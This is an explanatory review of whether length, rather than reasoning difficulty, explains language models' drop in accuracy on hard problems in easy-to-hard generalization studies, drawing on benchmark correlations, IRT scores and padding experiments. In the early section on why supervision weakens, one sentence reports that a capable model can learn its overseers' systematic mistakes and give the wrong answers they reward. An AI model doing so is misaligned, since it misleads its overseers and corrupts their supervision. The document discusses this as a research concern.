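# How Input and Output Length Can Be Mistaken for Difficulty in Easy-to-Hard Generalization

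## Easy-to-hard generalization and the three lengths that vary with difficulty

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard test problems after training only on easy ones. Most current work on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn first from a very large body of text and then from a much smaller set of questions with known answers. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model on solved mathematics problems from the lower levels of a school competition and test it on problems from the upper levels. A problem's difficulty is how likely people or models are to get it wrong. Measures of difficulty include school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and which models get the problem wrong.

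Language models usually do worse on hard problems. But hard problems also tend to have longer statements and longer solutions, and a model can fail on a long problem for reasons that have little to do with how hard the reasoning is. It may miss a condition in the middle of a long statement, or reach its output limit before it gives an answer. A drop in accuracy from easy to hard problems could therefore come from harder reasoning, greater length, or both, and we can't tell which without checking the effect of length.

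### Why train on easy problems at all

A training label is an answer that someone vouches for, and such answers take a lot of work to produce for hard problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The benchmark was unreliable even after expert vetting, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

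Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, has the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, in which 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-checked edition of the exam, contains 668 items that passed verification and 1,143 that experts repaired. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on this edition than on the original, so part of their apparent weakness on hard questions came from faults in the exam.

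Human accuracy is lower on the harder benchmark. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that experts get 89.8% right on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives three reasons why supervision gets worse at the edge of human knowledge. Experts disagree, which makes the labels noisy; overseers make systematic mistakes; and specialist labour or physical experiments are too expensive to buy in quantity. It describes systematic mistakes as the most challenging case, because a capable model can learn what its overseers get wrong and give the wrong answers they will reward.

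People can label easy problems cheaply and usually correctly. If what a model learns from those problems carries over to hard ones, nobody needs to label the hard ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this hope for AI agents that do safety research. Some of that research consists of judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as what a batch of honesty tests implies about a model's behaviour after release. Training the agents directly on human approval would teach them the same errors. One alternative is to break the work into parts that people can check. The other is to train on easier tasks and rely on transfer, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the transfer directly if nobody can evaluate the hard task.

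Experiments therefore use stand-ins, which are problems harder than those in the training set but with known answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They gave their models solutions at levels 1 to 3 but only the questions at levels 4 and 5, and kept the answers to those harder questions for scoring. Extrapolating from such an experiment to problems without known answers requires knowing why accuracy fell on the stand-ins as well as how much it fell.

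### The comparison and its score

Hase and colleagues gave the comparison a standard form. They start from one pretrained model and make three versions of it. One learns from labelled easy problems, one from the same number of labelled hard problems, and one gets no labelled examples at all. All three then take the same hard test. The version with hard labels shows roughly what good supervision on hard problems would buy, and the version without labels shows what the model could already do. The score is the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

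SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is an accuracy on the hard test problems. Suppose the model without labels gets 40% of them right, the one with hard labels 60%, and the one with easy labels 55%. SGR is then 15/20, or 75%, which means that easy labels produced three-quarters of the gain that hard labels did.

SGR is unstable when hard labels add little over no training. If they add only 2 points, a one-point change in the easy-trained score moves SGR by 50 percentage points. SGR can also exceed 100%, and Sun and colleagues declined to report it for that reason, since training on easy problems alone sometimes beat training on every level. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead report how many points each trained model gains or loses against the same model without training, across ten grades of difficulty.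 Hase and colleagues mostly found an SGR between 70% and 100%, but Kordi and colleagues found limited transfer that shrank as the gap between training and test difficulty grew.

Length can affect these numbers in different ways. When an experimenter compares one model's accuracy on easy and hard test problems, the two sets of problems differ in length. SGR avoids this because every version of the model is tested on the same hard problems. But the versions were trained on different worked solutions, and solutions to hard problems are usually longer. An SGR below 100% may mean that the model didn't learn the harder reasoning from easy problems, but it may also mean that the easy training data contained no long solutions.

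### Three lengths and a token cap

Statement length is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in the problem as the model receives it. A long statement could lower accuracy on hard problems because the model has more conditions to track and more text in which it could miss one.

Solution length is the number of tokens or steps in a worked solution. Models usually write this working as a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. A long solution could lower accuracy because each added step is another chance to make an error, and because the model may never have written anything so long in training. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) point out in *Too long; didn't solve* that the model reads the problem statement but never sees the reference solution. The length of a human-written solution is therefore only a rough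 guide to how much the model must write, and another mathematician might solve the same problem in half the lines.

Demonstration length is the length of the worked solutions that the model learned from, either as training targets or as examples in its prompt. Short demonstrations could lower accuracy on hard problems by teaching the model to write briefly even when a problem needs a long solution. This length depends on who wrote the demonstrations as well as on the problems. Sun and colleagues replaced the solutions that come with MATH with model-written ones because the originals skip many steps. Such a replacement can change the length of the demonstrations without changing the difficulty of the training problems.

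The token cap is the largest number of tokens the experimenter lets the model generate. Unlike the three lengths, it is a property of the experiment rather than of a problem or solution. A low cap could lower accuracy on hard problems by cutting off the output before the answer appears (truncation), which a grader normally marks as a failure.

In practice, several of these lengths change together. Hase and colleagues used GSM8k, a dataset of grade-school word problems, among others. They counted problems with two or three solution steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard, used the dataset's own reasoning chains as demonstrations, and capped outputs at 300 tokens. A model shown only easy demonstrations therefore had to write solutions to hard problems that were at least twice as long, counted in steps, as any it had seen, while staying within the token limit. Two more of their difficulty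 measures are themselves lengths, the number of words in the question and the number of characters in the answer. Length is a reasonable measure because a longer question can involve more premises, but using it this way makes difficulty and length the same variable.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes easy-to-hard generalization with the example of training on three-step planning problems and testing on five-step ones. Here too, a drop in accuracy would not by itself show whether the model did worse because the planning was harder or because it was longer.

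### An 18-point gap from length alone

A hypothetical test shows how much length can be confused with difficulty. It has 200 easy problems, 160 short and 40 long, and 200 hard problems, 40 short and 160 long. The model gets 80% of the short problems right and 50% of the long ones, regardless of difficulty.

| | Short problems correct | Long problems correct | All correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
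| Easy | 128 of 160 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 148 of 200 (74%) |
| Hard | 32 of 40 (80%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 112 of 200 (56%) |

Accuracy drops 18 points from easy to hard in the last column, but it doesn't change in any of the other columns. The drop occurs because the hard set has more long problems. They make up 80% of the hard set and 20% of the easy set, and the model's accuracy is 30 points lower on long problems. Multiplying the 60-percentage-point difference by 30 points gives the 18-point drop.

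Now suppose difficulty does matter and lowers accuracy by 10 points at each length, so that the model solves 70% of short hard problems and 40% of long ones. Overall accuracy on hard problems falls to 46%, and the reported gap grows to 28 points, of which difficulty accounts for 10. Length can also hide the effect of difficulty. Suppose the 10-point penalty stays the same but the two sets swap their proportions of short and long problems, so that most hard problems are short and most easy ones long. The model then scores 56% on the easy set and 64% on the hard set, which makes the hard problems look easier.

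SGR can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the model in the table was trained on easy problems, scoring 56% on the hard test. Suppose also that without training it solves 60% of short hard problems and 30% of long ones, or 36% overall, and that hard training raises these to 80% and 65%, or 68% overall. SGR is then 20/32, about 63%, which looks like a sizeable failure of transfer. But on the short hard problems, easy training also reaches 80%, so SGR is 100%. The whole shortfall comes from the long problems, where hard training may have helped more only because its demonstrations were longer. Testing this would require training on easy problems with long solutions and measuring SGR again.

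### Confounder or mediator

The meaning of the 18 points depends on why hard problems are long. A confounder is a third variable tied to both the supposed cause and the outcome, which can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. Suppose an examiner tends to add a story to advanced problems, which lengthens the statement without changing the mathematics, and the extra text causes the model to make mistakes. Length is then a confounder, and those mistakes are wrongly attributed to difficulty. Comparing easy and hard problems of equal length, or adjusting for length statistically, would correct this.

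A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts, so holding it fixed removes part of the effect. Solution length can mediate the effect of difficulty on accuracy, since some problems need long solutions because they are hard. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a three-step solution correctly 94% of the time and a twelve-step solution 78% of the time. An experimenter who compares only problems with equally long solutions would remove this part of the effect and might wrongly conclude that difficulty doesn't affect accuracy.

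The table above would look the same in both cases, so it can't show which one applies. Cabrera and colleagues found that models failed somewhat more often on problems with longer statements and on problems with longer reference solutions. They call length a "potential confounder" but present both findings as descriptive, not causal. Padding in a statement fits a confounder best, while the steps a solution needs look more like a mediator. The experimenter chose the demonstrations and token caps, and different choices might shrink the drop even if the test problems stayed the same.

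Anyone who hopes to supervise capable models with easy data needs to know whether a reported drop on hard problems reflects a limit of transfer or a limit on length. A model that fails because it cannot handle length may need a higher token cap, longer demonstrations, or practice on long easy problems, none of which requires hard labels. If accuracy still falls when the lengths match and the model has ample room to write, easy training has probably left out something that the hard problems need, and more easy data of the same kind may not supply it.

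## How closely length follows difficulty in common datasets

Length can explain a drop in accuracy on hard problems only if the hard problems are longer and models fail more often on longer ones. These conditions hold more strongly in some datasets than in others. Models fail more often on problems with longer solutions in some mathematics datasets, but questions with longer answers are slightly easier in several multiple-choice benchmarks.

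Most of the published figures are Spearman correlations, which compare how problems rank by length with how they rank by difficulty. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match exactly, 0 if difficulty tends neither to rise nor to fall with length, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Failure rates on 607 new mathematics problems

Cabrera and colleagues used 607 problems that a team including mathematics researchers and International Mathematical Olympiad medallists wrote between November 2025 and January 2026. Each problem has a single whole-number answer and a worked solution by the person who wrote it. The problems were not online when the models attempted them, so memorised answers are unlikely to have affected the results. Five models, including GPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried each problem five times. GPT 5 failed least often, on 42% of attempts, and GPT 4.1 failed most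 often, on 86%.

A problem's average failure rate had a correlation of 0.28 with the number of words in its statement and 0.32 with the number of words in its reference solution. Squaring these figures suggests that statement length accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the failure ranking and solution length for roughly 10%, so most of the differences between these problems have some other source. Input limits do not explain them, since every statement fits comfortably within what the models can accept.

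A correlation doesn't show how many percentage points of accuracy go with a given change in length. For that, Cabrera and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates an average trend across all the models and lets each model depart from it:

x_im = β₀ + β₁L_i + u_m + v_mL_i + ε_im

Here x_im is the share of model m's five attempts at problem i that failed, and L_i is log(1 + word count) for that problem. β₀ is the average failure rate across models when L = 0, and β₁ is the average slope, meaning the change in failure rate for each unit of L. u_m raises or lowers the line for model m, v_m makes it steeper or flatter, and ε_im is the remaining error.

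The slope β₁ was 0.118 (standard error 0.037) for statement length and 0.137 (standard error 0.026) for solution length. Doubling a word count adds about 0.69 to its natural logarithm, so a statement twice as long goes with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher (0.69 × 0.118), and a reference solution twice as long with one about 9.5 points higher. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, so these figures assume natural logarithms, the usual convention in statistics. With base-10 logarithms, they would be about 3.6 and 4.1 points.

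If the hard problems in a test had statements four times as long as the easy ones (two doublings), the slope would predict a gap of about 16 points on the natural-log reading, close to the 18 points in the hypothetical test described earlier. But we can't attribute those 16 points to length, because the slope also reflects any other differences between short and long problems.

Cabrera and colleagues don't claim that length causes the failures, and the design of their regressions shows why. The regressions contain no separate measure of how hard the mathematics is. If harder ideas take more words to state, the slope for statement length partly measures the difficulty of the ideas. The two lengths were also fitted in separate regressions, so the results can't show whether a long statement matters once the solution length is fixed. Finally, the regressions have no term for the individual problem,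 so they treat five models' results on one problem as separate pieces of evidence, although all five may fail an unusually hard problem. This probably makes the slopes look more precise than they are.

The way the problems were chosen probably weakens the link between length and failure. The team tested drafts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking, and rejected or revised any that didn't make the models fail. A short problem could stay in the set only if it was hard for some other reason, so the set has few problems that are both short and easy. The link could be stronger in an ordinary benchmark with a full range of difficulty.

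Models may also differ in how sensitive they are to length. Cabrera and colleagues describe the variation between models' slopes as very small, but for statement length the estimated variance of 0.006 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08, two-thirds of the average slope. Five models are too few to be sure, but a length correction that suits one model may not suit another.

### Why the sign changes between benchmarks

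Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from a table of right and wrong answers. They treated language models as the test-takers and used the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − b_i))

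θ_j is the ability of the model and b_i the difficulty of the question, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit below, 27%. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole table.

The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, which had results from more than 4,300 models for each of the six main datasets. Kordi and colleagues then compared the IRT difficulties with simpler measures, including several kinds of length. These are some of the correlations they report:

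| Dataset | Type of question | Length measure | Correlation with IRT difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, level 5 only | Competition mathematics | Characters in the answer | 0.56 |
| MATH, level 5 only | Competition mathematics | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| GSM8k | Grade-school word problems | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | Words in the question | 0.42 |
| MuSR | Questions about long stories | Characters in the answer | −0.13 |
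| GPQA-Extended | Graduate science, multiple choice | Characters in the answer | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions, multiple choice | Characters in the answer | −0.28 |

The 0.56 correlation calls for some caution because the paper contradicts itself. The text reports this figure, but the caption to the full set of correlations describes those for answer length as consistently negative and doesn't list MATH among the moderate positive results.

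Kordi and colleagues don't test why the sign changes, but the format of the answers is a likely reason. In a multiple-choice benchmark the answer is one of the options, so its length has little to do with the length of the working. A number only a few characters long may require a long calculation, while a definition that fills a sentence may require only recall. Two of the paper's examples fit this pattern. One of the hardest MMLU-Pro questions asks for the smallest sample that would give a poll a certain margin of error, and its options are numbers of at most four digits. One of the easiest GPQA-Extended questions asks about a method of depositing thin films, and its options are whole sentences. Two examples can't establish the explanation, but they show how longer answers could go with easier questions.

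Hase and colleagues found a similar exception with an older model, Llama-2-70b. Its accuracy fell as problems got harder by almost every measure of difficulty they tried, including question length, but not by answer length in MMLU. They left answer length out for StrategyQA because its questions are all yes/no, so counting characters would only have separated the answer "no" from the answer "yes".

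Worked solutions in GSM8k usually give one small calculation per step, so the number of steps is close to the number of operations the problem requires. The operations are simple arithmetic, so little besides their number makes one problem harder than another. It makes sense, then, that the step count follows difficulty fairly well.

On the competition problems in MATH, however, the number of steps has almost no relation to difficulty. Three things could explain this. Finding the right idea is the hard part, and a problem may need only a few steps after that. The solutions supplied with MATH also skip many steps, so the count depends partly on how much the author chose to write down. And the leaderboard uses only level 5, the hardest level, which narrows the range of difficulty and makes any correlation harder to detect.

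The strong relation between answer length and difficulty on the same problems is harder to explain. Kordi and colleagues define answer length as the number of characters in the answer, which could mean the whole worked solution or only the final expression. If it means the whole solution, character count and step count give very different results for the same text. If it means the final expression, a long answer such as a polynomial gives the model more places to make a mistake and an automatic grader more chances to reject a correct answer for being written in a different form.

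On BBH, the problem statement may get longer because the reasoning gets harder. The benchmark includes logic puzzles in which the solver must order three, five or seven objects. Each extra object lengthens the question and adds possible orderings to rule out. Part of the correlation may also come from mixing tasks, since BBH contains both one-line logical expressions and long puzzles.

Because of these differences, researchers cannot apply a length correction from one dataset to another. Hard GSM8k problems are likely to need longer solutions than easy ones. On MMLU-Pro, answer length, if it has any effect, is more likely to hide part of the effect of difficulty than to exaggerate it.

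### Bookkeeping and length

If length goes with difficulty on GSM8k, that still leaves open what makes the longer problems hard. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations of difficulty that a person could read and check. They estimated IRT difficulties from the answers of 5,000 models, then showed a language model groups of easy and hard questions and asked it to propose reasons for the difference. A second language model marked which questions each reason applied to, and the researchers kept the reasons that best predicted difficulty.

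For GSM8k, the top reason was "multistep bookkeeping", in which the solver has to keep intermediate results for later calculations. The 51% of test questions that required it were about 1.5 units harder on the IRT scale than the rest, enough to lower a model's chance of success from 50% to 18%. The standardised difference was 0.90, a large effect by the usual convention. Questions that required the solver to work out a rate, ratio or percentage had a larger difference, 1.17, but made up only 9% of the set.

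Most of the top reasons concern what the solver has to do, and Cui and colleagues contrast them with surface features such as question length. This is good evidence that word count alone explains difficulty poorly, but it doesn't separate bookkeeping from solution length. A problem with more intermediate results usually needs more steps, so the 0.49 correlation on GSM8k may measure the same thing. If so, solution length is at least partly a mediator.

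Cui and colleagues also edited questions to test whether the reasons they gave for difficulty actually cause it. On GSM8k, edits meant to make questions harder lowered average accuracy from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make other questions easier raised it from 26% to 58%. They tested the edits on a smaller group of models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the question and then measured the result. But at least some of the edits also changed length. One question asks for the total price of three kinds of clothing. The harder version adds a fourth kind, which lengthens the question by a few words and the solution by another multiplication. The easier version of a question about walking distances removes one of four dogs, along with the sentence that gave its distance. If accuracy falls after an edit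 that adds an item, the cause could be the extra item to keep track of, the extra text, or the extra calculation.

### When easy means short

Some studies use length as the measure of difficulty, which avoids the question of how closely length follows difficulty. For their measures based on question and answer length, Hase and colleagues classed problems below the 30th percentile as easy and those above the 70th as hard.

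Such a split has no long easy problems or short hard ones, so easy and hard problems can't be compared at equal length, as they were in the hypothetical test to reveal the effect of length. The same applies to their split of GSM8k by number of steps.

The split is still useful because step count follows IRT difficulty on GSM8k, but the result is limited evidence about other kinds of difficulty. Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations between their measures, so a question that counts as hard because it is long may not be hard by school grade or expert rating. They concluded that researchers should test easy-to-hard generalization with several measures. This also helps avoid mistaking length for difficulty, as long as at least one measure doesn't count words, characters or steps.

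In *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained models to make a serious attempt at a problem before replying that they don't know the answer. They assumed that the number of reasoning steps needed to reach a correct answer is a reasonable estimate of a problem's difficulty, so they penalized a model for giving up after fewer steps than the starting model's average and rewarded it for giving up after more.

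They argue that each step resembles an elementary operation in a computer program, and that complex problems need more operations. Errors also accumulate. This is plausible for planning puzzles and arithmetic, where most steps are routine. It is less convincing for problems that depend on finding one unusual idea, and the near-zero correlation for steps on MATH is a reason to doubt it. But that correlation isn't a direct test of the assumption, because Zhao and colleagues counted the steps that a model wrote.

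### Difficulty scores that absorb length

IRT can have the same problem, even though nobody has to decide in advance that long questions are hard. The one-parameter model gives each question a single difficulty score, which depends only on which models got it wrong. Cui and colleagues note that when the same models answer every question, ranking the questions by IRT difficulty is the same as ranking them by average accuracy. Anything that makes models fail a question raises its score, even if it has nothing to do with reasoning.

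Wrong reference answers can make questions seem harder than they are. Cui and colleagues found that about 1% of their GSM8k test questions had a reference answer that conflicted with the correct solution. These questions scored more than three units harder than the rest. They may have been quite easy to solve, but models that solved them were marked wrong. Kordi and colleagues found five mislabelled questions in the hardest tenth of GSM8k, too few to explain the scores as a whole.

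Length could affect the scores in the same way. Questions will receive higher difficulties if their long statements distract models or if a token cap cuts off their long solutions before the answer. Suppose equally able models would solve each of two problems 60% of the time without a token cap. One problem needs a long solution, and the cap cuts off 30% of the outputs that would have been correct. The success rate on that problem falls to 42%, and its estimated difficulty under the one-parameter model is 0.73 units higher than the other problem's, although the reasoning is no harder.

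This could have happened to the scores that Kordi and colleagues used, particularly on MATH, where answers are written out and the reported correlation with answer length is highest, but this is an inference that no study has yet tested. Kordi and colleagues give the cap for their own evaluations, 256 new tokens, but not the caps behind the leaderboard's results on MATH and GSM8k. Without those caps, nobody can tell whether any answers were cut off, or how many.

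The public record of the evaluation software doesn't settle the matter. EleutherAI's *lm eval*, the page for a widely used evaluation package, lists new leaderboard tasks as added in July 2024. According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, a bug in version 0.4.0 of the package sometimes ended outputs too soon, and the next version fixed it. It is unclear whether the bug affected any leaderboard scores. In a forum post titled *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user of the package reported different results from the published ones and asked for the exact version and command used to produce them.

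Kordi and colleagues checked their difficulty scores in two ways, but neither check rules out an effect of length. In one, they refitted the IRT model using only a quarter of the language models and got almost the same ranking of questions, with correlations of at least 0.998. This shows that the ranking is stable, but if the same length cap applied to every model, it would affect the same long problems in every subset, and the ranking would be just as stable.

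They also tested newer Qwen3 models, whose answers had not contributed to the scores, and found that accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. But according to the paper's evaluation settings, these runs also had the 256-token cap. If truncation made long problems look hard on the leaderboard, the cap could have made the new models fail many of the same problems.

Truncation can't explain every correlation. In some multiple-choice tests, including ARC and MMLU as Hase and colleagues scored them, the evaluator compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, so there is no written answer for a cap on output length to cut off. For MATH, the most direct test for an effect of truncation would be to rerun a sample of the leaderboard's models with a much higher cap and refit the difficulties. If the problems with long solutions became easier relative to the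 others, the original difficulty scores partly reflected the cap.

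## Longer problem statements lower accuracy on the same problem

Longer problem statements often describe harder problems. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher can add text that doesn't change a problem's answer and compare accuracy with and without it. Extra text alone often makes models fail. But most of these experiments added thousands of tokens, far more than the usual difference in length between easy and hard benchmark problems, and some recent models lose very little accuracy.

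### Adding text to a fixed problem

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote 300 true-or-false questions that each required two facts. In one example, the model reads that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and, in a separate paragraph, that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. It must decide whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. The shortest version of each question had about 250 tokens. Levy and colleagues extended it in stages to about 3,000 by surrounding the two paragraphs with padding, which is text irrelevant to the answer.

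The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from 92% to 68% as inputs grew longer. When the two relevant paragraphs were adjacent, the decline became clear only beyond about 500 tokens. It was steeper when padding separated them. Asking for a chain of thought raised accuracy but slowed the decline only for GPT-4. On longer inputs, the models refused to answer more often, and most of them more often wrote the answer before the reasoning.

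These models had to find two facts among irrelevant paragraphs, so they may have failed at the search rather than the reasoning. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out. They put the problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and essays between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem and question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

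Reciting a text on request doesn't prove that the model uses it when solving the problem. A second experiment by Du and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They had Mistral-7B, another small open model, first copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from the copy alone. On GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of input, this raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could find the problem and solve it, but it did much worse with the essays still in the input.

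The accuracy of larger commercial models changed less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space in place of the essays, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on GSM8K and lost 4 on MMLU. The paper also reports that Claude lost 68 points on MMLU, but its Claude results are hard to rely on because two of the four rows are identical and the table and the text name different versions of the model.

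### Reasoning models after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare

Newer models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which could protect them from distracting input. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested this by placing 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled "old data", in front of each problem. They used 400 olympiad mathematics problems and the Diamond subset of GPQA.

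| Model | Olympiad accuracy, alone | Olympiad accuracy, after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning tokens (olympiad) | GPQA accuracy, alone | GPQA accuracy, after Shakespeare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% | 78.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% | 81.6% | 78.0% |
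| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Every model reasoned more briefly after the plays. On the olympiad problems, the models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. On GPQA, this pattern holds only at the extremes, for gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. With 400 problems, Gemini's loss of 2.5 points could be due to chance, but gpt-oss-120b's losses are too large for that. Only Kimi K2 Thinking reached the 80,000-token cap, on fewer than 2% of its attempts, so truncation doesn't explain the results.

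The losses also depend on the task. On a set of 1,055 programming problems, Qwen3.5-27B lost 2 points and gpt-oss-120b lost 1, although both again wrote far fewer reasoning tokens.

### Four possible causes

One possible cause is that long inputs put tokens at positions the model rarely saw in training. Models use the distance between tokens, and a distance of 30,000 tokens can occur only in a very long document. Du and colleagues tested this by masking the padding between the problem and the question, so that the model could attend only to those two parts but they stayed just as far apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost 19.6 points on GSM8K and Mistral-7B lost 15.1. Because the masked padding could not distract the models, the distance itself must have caused the drops.

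With 3,750 masked tokens, the losses on GSM8K were only 1.7 and 2.1 points. Masking may itself do some harm, because ordinary training text contains nothing like a large gap of tokens the model can't see. On a programming task, Llama-3.1-8B lost 50 points with masked padding but 19.4 with the same amount of blank space.

Another possible explanation is that padding takes attention away from the problem. Attention sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. The weights add up to one, so padding reduces the weight on the problem unless the model gives the padding almost none. To test this separately from distance, Du and colleagues moved the blank space to the front, which left the problem right next to the question. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 17 for Mistral-7B. Reduced attention to the problem could explain this loss, since the gap between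 problem and question was no longer a factor.

A test by Levy and colleagues suggests that thinly spread attention isn't the whole explanation either. They lengthened the input by repeating the two relevant paragraphs, so attention spread over the copies would still fall on useful text. At least some of the models became less accurate anyway, though GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lost less accuracy than with irrelevant padding.

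Irrelevant text may also lower accuracy because it resembles the relevant text. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, surrounded a target problem with other problems of the same type and told the model to answer only the target. They kept the number of extra problems fixed and varied how similar those problems were to the target. If the target is about Julia's scones, a dissimilar problem might be about Gavin's catches in a ball game and a similar one about Julia's cookies.

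Nine extra problems similar to the one being asked lowered the average accuracy of five open models on arithmetic word problems from 87.8% to 79.7%. The effect was larger on analogy puzzles, in which the model infers a rule from examples. Four extra sets of similar examples that followed a different rule lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 21.0%. But on a third task, in which the model follows a chain of made-up substances, similar extra chains raised accuracy by 4 points. The names in the question identify the right chain, so the other chains can't supply a plausible wrong answer.

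This helps explain one of Levy and colleagues' results. They expected padding from unrelated books to be easier to ignore than padding from other questions of the same type, but the book text mostly did more harm. They had removed any paragraph that mentioned a person or place from the target question, so the similar padding couldn't be confused with the facts the model needed. Rodionov and colleagues also found that replacing Shakespeare padding with olympiad lemmas and proofs changed accuracy by at most half a point. The harm comes from text that the model could mistake for part of the problem, and a shared subject seems to matter little.

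The fourth candidate explanation is shortened reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues found that in Qwen3-32B's solutions to MATH problems, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, while the part after it shrank by 36%, so most of the loss was in checking. They also removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when given the problem alone, but 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text preceded the problem. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text must have made the model more likely to stop.

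If less checking causes the errors, more checking should reduce them. Rodionov and colleagues added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning written after the Shakespeare text. Gemma 4 31B's olympiad accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the input, and to 71.8% with the plays removed, close to its normal 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, rising from 67.8% to 69.3% even with the plays removed, against a normal 74.5%. Missing checks therefore explain much of Gemma's loss, but adding a check recovers most of the loss only when the irrelevant text is removed.

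A training experiment gave a similar result. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3, on examples that included irrelevant text. After this training, the model's reasoning was almost as long with 32,000 tokens of padding as without it. The padding still lowered accuracy on MATH by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training, so restoring the length of the reasoning recovered little of the lost accuracy.

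### Whether hard problems lose more

Shorter reasoning should lower accuracy most on problems where a first answer is often wrong. Rodionov and colleagues checked this on 30 of the olympiad problems, with 50 attempts per problem in each condition. They sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard by how often the model solved them without padding. For both models they tested, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard problems.

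The sample is only thirty selected problems, all from olympiads, so "easy" here means easy for a strong model. But the sorting probably doesn't create the pattern. Some problems are in the hard group partly because the model was unlucky in the runs without padding. The model would tend to do better on those problems in new runs, which would make the loss on hard problems look smaller.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, looked for the same interaction in a much larger set. They collected 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens from 17 existing tasks and gave them to four models. They measured difficulty as reasoning depth, the number of steps on the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. To see whether length costs more on deeper questions, they fitted a model of this form:

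expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = α_task + α_model + β_L·L + β_D·D + γ·L·D + (terms for the evidence)

L and D are the logarithms of length and depth, standardized to mean zero and standard deviation one. The two α terms account for some tasks being easier and some models being better. The slope for length is β_L + γ·D, so a negative γ means length lowers accuracy more as depth increases. The evidence terms describe how much of the document the answer depends on and how widely the relevant passages are scattered.

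In the simpler version without γ, an increase in length from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a task was associated with a 1.66-point drop in score. With γ included, the drop was 1.16 points on shallow questions and 1.82 on deep ones. The 95% confidence interval for this 0.66-point difference ranges from a drop 0.10 points smaller on deep questions to one 1.43 points larger, so the data can't establish the expected larger effect of length on deep questions.

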